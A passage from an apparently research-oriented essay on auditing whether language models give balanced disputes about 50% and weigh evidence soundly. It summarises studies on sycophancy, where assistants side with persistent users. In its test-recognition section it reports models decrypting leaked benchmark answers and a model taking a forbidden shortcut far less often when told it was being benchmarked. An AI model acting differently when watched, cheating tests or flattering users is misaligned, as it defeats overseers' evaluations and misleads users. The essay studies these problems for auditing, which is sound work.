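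Shao and colleagues also tried grouping the reports by source, but found no sign that this helped more with copies than with independent reports. They contrast their work with an earlier study of record grouping, in which the texts in a group were partial copies that also contained complementary information. That study's standard gave every group a weight of one, so a model could score worse for giving proper weight to the new information in a partial copy.

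In a real literature, readers have to work out for themselves how closely two reports are related. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* mentions other work in which models recognised that reports shared a source but did not always allow for it. In the paper's own tests, every source issued three reports, so it did not test the case that matters most for balanced items, where one side's study is retold more often than the other's. An auditor could test that by describing two equally strong trials with opposite results and adding two news stories about one of them. If there were no other reason to favour either side, the correct probability would still be 50%.

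### Arguments for each side

News stories and reviews often contain arguments rather than results. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) measures how much arguments influence which side a model takes. It uses 107 contentious issues, with human-written arguments for both sides, from ProCon, a website run by Encyclopaedia Britannica. Nine models had to choose a side when the prompt contained no arguments, arguments for one side only, three arguments for one side and one for the other, and equal numbers for each side.

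The models often took a firm position before they had seen any arguments. In 38.6% of the combinations of model and issue, at least 95% of the model's initial answers took the same side. Authoritative arguments could still easily change the side that models took on most issues. In one of the odd exceptions, Llama 3.1 8B's answers shifted 12 percentage points in favour of banning TikTok when it read only arguments against a ban.

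These percentages are shares of repeated answers, not probabilities. Many of the issues are matters of opinion, such as whether golf is a sport, so they have no correct amount of change. The study's score for open-mindedness gives the greatest weight to changes caused by balanced arguments. By Bayes' rule, arguments of equal strength on both sides should leave a probability unchanged, so a high score isn't necessarily good, and Triedman and Shmatikov don't say that it is.

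The design would still work well in an audit that used factual claims and asked for a probability. The four conditions would show the model's initial probability and how each set of arguments changes it. The auditor should also count refusals in each condition. Claude Opus 4 refused to take a side on gun control 83% of the time when the prompt contained no arguments, but Claude models refused far less often when it contained any, even balanced ones.

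### When the two sides are equal

Three of the studies include something close to an evenly balanced dispute. In EDB-Bio, the researchers took the clearest supporting result for a hypothesis and made an opposing one by reversing the direction of the effect. They showed each model the two results separately and then together. If a model combines evidence consistently, its response to the pair should equal the sum of its responses to the two separate results.

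GPT-5.6-Sol was off by 0.26 decibans, which is like answering 51.5% when the answer should be 50%. Claude Opus 5 was off by 1.55 decibans (like answering 59%), and Qwen3 without thinking was off by 7.5 (85%). Training reduced that last error to about 1 deciban in the Ibis0 models that write their probabilities as text.

This is encouraging for the frontier models, but it doesn't show that the two results cancelled out. Suppose a model treats the supporting result as worth 6 decibans and its mirror image as worth only 2 in the opposite direction. By those weights, the pair should raise the model's probability by 4 decibans, from 50% to about 72%. If it does, the test would find no inconsistency, but an auditor who had judged the two results equally strong would say that the model favours the thesis.

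Nazzal's set included patients whose symptoms were designed to favour neither diagnosis. GPT-4.1 nano's average confidence on these was between 64% and 71%, and it tended to choose depression. It also reported needing more information in all 27 answers, so it could identify inconclusive evidence even though its stated confidence favoured one diagnosis.

Debates produced the highest confidence. In Prasad and Nguyen's study, the models averaged 72.9% confidence that they would win at the start of a debate and 83% by the end. The average across both sides should have stayed at 50%, because both opponents had read the same exchange and a rise on one side should have come with an equal fall on the other. But these models were acting as advocates, so their stated confidence is weak evidence of what they would answer if asked neutrally whether the claim was true.

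The 72.9% in the debates and the 72.8% in Nazzal's medical cases look like the same result, but they have almost nothing in common. The studies in this section ask for different numbers and compare them with different standards:

| Study | What the number represents | What it is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| EDB-Bio | Probability of a given claim | Results of hidden experiments |
| Michael and colleagues | Mostly the probability that the model's own answer is right | Known answers and life tables |
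| Kim and colleagues | Probability that the model's own answer is right | Known answers |
| Nazzal | Probability that the chosen diagnosis is right | Diagnoses built into invented cases |
| Shao and colleagues | Probability of a given claim | An exact calculation |
| Triedman and Shmatikov | Share of answers that take one side | The same model's answers without arguments |
| Prasad and Nguyen | Chance of winning a debate | An average of 50% for the two sides |

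The models also range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 5.5, so a difference between two studies could come from the models, the question or the standard.

EDB-Bio and the double-counting study are the easiest to compare, because in both of them recent models estimate the probability of a given claim. In the double-counting study, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol combined independent reports almost perfectly when the prompt stated how reliable each report was. On EDB-Bio, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol had to judge for themselves how strong a biological result was and how likely the hypothesis had been beforehand, and their probabilities were worse than answering 50% every time. The newer models might have done better on EDB-Bio, but the contrast suggests that the arithmetic of combining evidence is no longer the main difficulty. For balanced items about real research, models also have to choose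 a starting probability and judge how strong each study is, which is harder. None of these experiments tested those skills on an open scientific question with substantial evidence on both sides.

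## What a score can and cannot show

A model does well in an audit if it gives balanced theses about 50%, calls the evidence on them inconclusive, and still answers the settled items correctly. This result doesn't by itself show that the model weighs evidence well, because it could have other causes. The model might have been trained to hedge on controversial topics, or it might have memorised that reviewers call these questions open. It might also answer 50% to any pair of opposed claims when it can't determine which is true, or detect that it is being tested and take more care than usual.

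These explanations all predict the same answers on the original items, so the auditor needs follow-up tests on which they predict different ones.

### Tilting the evidence

The most useful follow-up changes the evidence by a known amount. The auditor can do this with the invented drug described earlier, which has a 50% chance of working and is tested in independent trials that are each right 80% of the time. With one trial on each side, the correct probability that the drug works is 50%. Suppose the model answers 50%, as it did on the audit's balanced items. The auditor then adds a second favourable trial in a new conversation. The evidence now favours the drug 4:1, so the correct answer is 80%.

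If the model answers 80%, both that answer and its earlier 50% were based on the trials. If it answers 50% again, it would probably have given that answer whatever the trials had found, and its good score on balanced items shows only that its usual answer happened to match the answer key.

A single tilt can leave some doubt, because a model might just report the share of trials that favour the drug:

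| Trials for and against the drug | Correct probability | Share of trials in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for, 1 against | 50% | 50% |
| 2 for, 1 against | 80% | 67% |
| 1 for, 2 against | 20% | 33% |
| 3 for, 1 against | 94% | 75% |
| 5 for, 4 against | 80% | 56% |

Balanced items cannot reveal this mistake, because both methods give 50% when the trials are evenly split. The mistake is easiest to see in the last row, where the correct answer is still 80% but the share has fallen to 56%.

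A model may also move in the right direction but not far enough. If it answers 60% when the evidence is 4:1, it has moved 1.8 decibans from 50% instead of 6.

The best recent models combined independent reports well in the double-counting study, so they should find invented trials easy. An answer of 80% on such trials therefore shows only that a model doesn't always answer 50%, not how it reached its answer on a real question such as moderate drinking. The auditor can also add hypothetical evidence to the real question, by asking what the probability would be if a new trial reported a result four times as likely under the thesis as under the antithesis. A model that had given the thesis 40% should now give it 73%.

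### Hedging habits and remembered conclusions

An auditor can test whether a model hedges because a topic is controversial by changing the topic and keeping the evidence the same. For example, the auditor can give the same base rate and trial results for two invented claims, one that a fertiliser raises crop yields and one that a gun law reduces burglaries in a fictional country. A model that gives 80% for the fertiliser claim and 55% for the gun law claim is reacting to the topic.

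Memory is harder to rule out as the reason for a good score. A model that has read many reviews describing the evidence on a question as "mixed" can repeat that conclusion without weighing the evidence. A user may not mind, since the answer is right, but the model will be less useful on a new dispute that nobody has reviewed.

To test this, the auditor can invent a dispute and describe the studies without saying how reliable they are. Suppose a cohort study finds that people who drink a fictional herbal tea have fewer headaches, but it counts people who gave up the tea because of headaches as non-drinkers. A small randomised trial finds no clear effect. In another version, the cohort study classifies the former drinkers correctly and finds the same benefit. Nobody can calculate exact probabilities, but the model should be more confident that the tea reduces headaches when given the corrected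 version. The model may recognise the flaw from alcohol research in its training data, which is a sensible use of that information.

Keeping the items private matters even more if the model can search the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how benchmark answers leak onto public web pages, and reports cases where the model recognised the test and decrypted its answers. An auditor should therefore keep the answer key offline.

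### Hiding the format in ordinary requests

A model that answered 50% to every pair of claims would fail the settled items, but those items wouldn't reveal a model that answered 50% only when it didn't remember an answer. To remove the cue given by the paired claims, the auditor can put the same dispute into an ordinary request, such as one for a paragraph in a running club's newsletter on whether a daily glass of wine is good for the heart. Graders then check whether the paragraph takes a side.

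Results from a related test suggest that this change of format could matter a great deal. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) introduced llm-bias-bench, which covers 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese, including abortion, taxes, free will and vaccine safety. It compares how assistants respond in two kinds of five-turn conversation, with Claude Opus 4.6 playing the user. In direct conversations, Claude kept pressing the assistant for an opinion, while in indirect ones it argued with the assistant about the topic without ever asking what it thought.

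The researchers ran each conversation in three versions, with a user who agreed with a claim, one who disagreed and one who was undecided. An AI judge then classified the assistant's last reply. If the assistant sided with both the user who agreed and the user who disagreed, the researchers labelled its behaviour on that topic sycophantic.

Across 13 assistants, the median share of topics with this label was 50% for direct questions and 79% for indirect debate. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 21% to 87%, while Kimi K2 fell from 32% to 24% and Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed below 10% in both. On scientific questions with a clear answer, nearly all the models held their position when asked directly, but some gave way on vaccines, climate change or evolution when the user argued.

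An assistant's overall label for a topic, such as "agrees", "neutral" or "sycophantic", often differed between direct and indirect conversations, from 24% of topics for Mistral Large 3 to 74% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that the two methods measure different things.

But some of these differences must be noise. When the researchers repeated 148 conversations with the same settings, the judge's verdict matched only 79% of the time. A topic's label depends on three verdicts, and if each had a 21% chance of changing, at least one would change about half the time. Not every changed verdict alters the label, but without repeating the whole direct test, we can't tell how much of the 24% to 74% comes from the method. Noise is a poor explanation for the rise in sycophancy, because random changes would not consistently favour the user.

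The indirect method doesn't necessarily uncover a hidden opinion either. The judge counted an assistant as taking the user's side if it conceded the user's arguments, but someone can admit that an argument is strong and still think the question is open. The results are better evidence of how assistants treat a persistent user than of their opinions.

A single neutral reply may reveal little about how a model will respond under pressure. In a sample of the direct conversations, assistants took a side 96% of the time by the fourth turn when an undecided user kept pressing for an opinion. The user had told them to pick a side, so some may have just been following that instruction. Auditors should still test whether a model intended for long conversations keeps calling the evidence inconclusive after several turns.

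### Whether choices fit the stated number

A newsletter paragraph can leave out uncertainty for lack of space, so the auditor should also give the model a decision to make. In a fresh conversation, the auditor describes the evenly balanced drug trials and asks whether a clinic should order the drug, with the aim of making the most money on average. In one version, the clinic gains £200 if the drug works and loses £100 if it doesn't. Ordering is worthwhile if the probability *p* that the drug works satisfies:

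200*p* > 100(1 − *p*), or *p* > 1/3

In another version, the clinic gains £100 or loses £200, and ordering is worthwhile only if *p* is above 2/3. A model that really uses 50% should order in the £200-gain version and decline in the £100-gain one. If it orders in both, it is acting as if the drug is at least 67% likely to work. If it declines in both, it may be assigning the drug a low probability of working, or it may be avoiding losses despite the instruction. Offering a deal that pays out if the drug fails would help distinguish these explanations, because only a model that assigns failure a high probability should readily accept.

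The model must make the decision in a separate conversation, because if it can see its earlier "50%", it can calculate the matching choice from it. The test would then measure arithmetic rather than whether the number affects what the model does.

### Recognising a test

Models are fairly good at identifying tests when someone asks them to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models the transcripts of 413 evaluations and 333 real uses, and asked whether each came from an evaluation. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model tested did best. Li and colleagues treat these results as an upper bound on what models notice unprompted, because the question alerts them to the possibility of a test.

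Models mention being tested much less often when they aren't asked about it. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), an AI judge searched the models' written reasoning for signs that they thought they were being evaluated. For 11 of 15 models, it found such signs less than 5% of the time in every condition.

But a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, so Anthropic also looks for signs inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found internal signals linking awareness of a test to something the model chose to do in 43% of its behavioural audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% of those of Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% of those of Claude Opus 5. An AI judge assigned the scores, and cheema objects that Anthropic does not report how much the awareness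 changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

None of these studies used the items in a dialectical audit, so their rates cannot show how often a model would recognise such an audit as a test. The audit's standard prompt, with its two labelled claims and list of four verdicts, probably looks like a test to most current models.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which adding statements about being tested to open-weight models' reasoning, or removing them, had little effect on the models' answers. It also cites experiments in which changing models' internal signals for test awareness shifted their safety-related behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link between detecting a test and behaving differently in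 it. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish tests from real use internally, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, a more recent model, a task designed to tempt it into a forbidden shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to Claude Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. The experiment took only a couple of days and tested a single added line, which peralice picked as the most telling prompt change from an earlier post, so the size of the effect may not be typical.

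Recognising that an audit is a test could raise or lower a model's score. The model might become more careful, or it might pick a side because most tests reward a definite answer. The auditor can check by adding a line such as "This question is part of a benchmark" to half of the standard prompts and half of the ordinary requests. If the line changes nothing in the standard prompts, being tested may not affect the model's answers, or the model may already have recognised the test. The ordinary requests help to distinguish these two explanations. If a model takes sides in the newsletter paragraph but stops when the line is present, recognition is probably improving its audit score.

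Evaluators already face this problem in safety testing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

### Stated confidence and internal signals

An auditor with access to a model's token probabilities might try to check its stated confidence against them. Qi and Lerman (2026) tried this with 12 health claims in *Confident but Conflicted*. Four were clearly false, four exaggerated a real effect, and four were broadly defensible but too absolute, so none was a balanced item. Four models rated each claim on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and stated their confidence.

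For two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.3-70B, the researchers also recorded the probability of each of the seven ratings. They summarised these as normalised entropy, *H*, which is 0 if one rating has all the probability and 1 if all seven are equally likely. They then calculated:

calibration gap = stated confidence − (1 − *H*)

A positive gap means that the model's stated confidence is higher than its token probabilities imply. Before the models saw any opposing evidence, Llama's stated confidence closely matched its token probabilities by this measure, while Qwen's did not.

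Part of Qwen's gap may come from the measure. Qwen's entropy stayed near 0.36 even on the clearly false claims, which Qi and Lerman attribute to how the model splits words into tokens. With entropy that high, a justified confidence of 95% would still produce a gap of 0.95 − (1 − 0.36) = 0.31. Entropy also doesn't depend on which ratings the probability is split between. An even split between "agree" and "somewhat agree" has the same entropy as an even split between "agree" and "disagree", although only the second shows uncertainty about which side is right.

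Qi and Lerman next showed the models a claim that contradicted their position. The claim's source ranged from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and its evidence from a 24-person pilot study to a large randomised trial. Qwen changed its rating slightly more when its calibration gap was larger (correlation 0.18). Llama showed no such link, but it changed its rating more when its entropy had changed more (correlation 0.19). These correlations explain only 3% to 4% of the variation, so neither signal would help an auditor much in predicting when a model will change its rating.

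Token probabilities are even harder to interpret when a model answers "50%". The model may give that answer a probability close to 1, and the resulting low entropy would show that the answer is stable, not that the model favours one side. Changing the evidence to favour one side is therefore a better check than reading the token probabilities.

### When the score is bad

A model that takes a side on 40% of the balanced items may be overconfident, but the auditor should first check for other explanations.

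A model whose answer falls outside the key's range may have started from a reasonable prior. For example, it might give a thesis 15% when the key accepts 30% to 70%. If few claims of that kind turn out to be true, 15% could be a sensible answer to balanced evidence. Low starting probabilities were sensible on EDB-Bio before its designers selected the hypotheses. If the prior is defensible, the key's range is too narrow. The auditor can ask in a separate conversation how often similar claims are true, and then tilt the evidence 4:1 towards the thesis. A model that starts at 15% and weighs the new evidence properly should move to 41%, which is still below 50%, so the auditor should judge how far the model moves and not which side of 50% it ends up on.

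The key may also be wrong. To check, the auditor can have somebody rewrite the model's explanation and the key's in the same style, then ask experts which fits the literature better without telling them where each came from. If the experts often prefer the model's, the auditor should correct the key and score every model again. The auditor can also rescore only the items for which two people independently wrote the same key. If the commitment rate falls from 40% to 15%, the model was mostly taking sides on items where the two people disagreed.

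The auditor can check for missing knowledge by repeating the item with written cases for both claims. If the model then calls the evidence inconclusive, web search might help. If it still takes a side, the problem is more likely to be how it uses the evidence. *Cherry-pick Override* reports this problem in two models, which often took a side even though they could find the opposing evidence.

Finally, the model may be guessing because guessing usually scores better than admitting uncertainty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". It argues that training models to do well on such tests teaches them to guess. It also reproduces an OpenAI result in which GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. That fits the argument, but reinforcement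 learning changes many things at once, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding guesses.

The paper's remedy is to state a confidence target in the prompt and penalise wrong answers so that guessing below the target lowers the expected score. For a target *t*, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, which is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper prints 2 points for 75%, but its own formula gives 3.) Because the prompt states the target, a model can adjust how readily it answers, so the same model can do best at every target. The paper calls this ability behavioural calibration.

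An auditor can use these targets on balanced items without knowing the right answers. The model chooses claim A, claim B or "I don't know" in a separate conversation for each target. If it gives claim A a probability of 60%, it should choose A at a target of 50% and decline to answer at 75% and 90%. A model that takes sides under the standard prompt but declines at 75% was probably guessing because nothing in the prompt discouraged it. If a model still chooses a side at 90%, where the prompt does discourage guessing, overconfidence is the more likely explanation. The auditor should run the same targets on the settled items, because a model that also declines those at 90% may just be reacting to the threat of a penalty.
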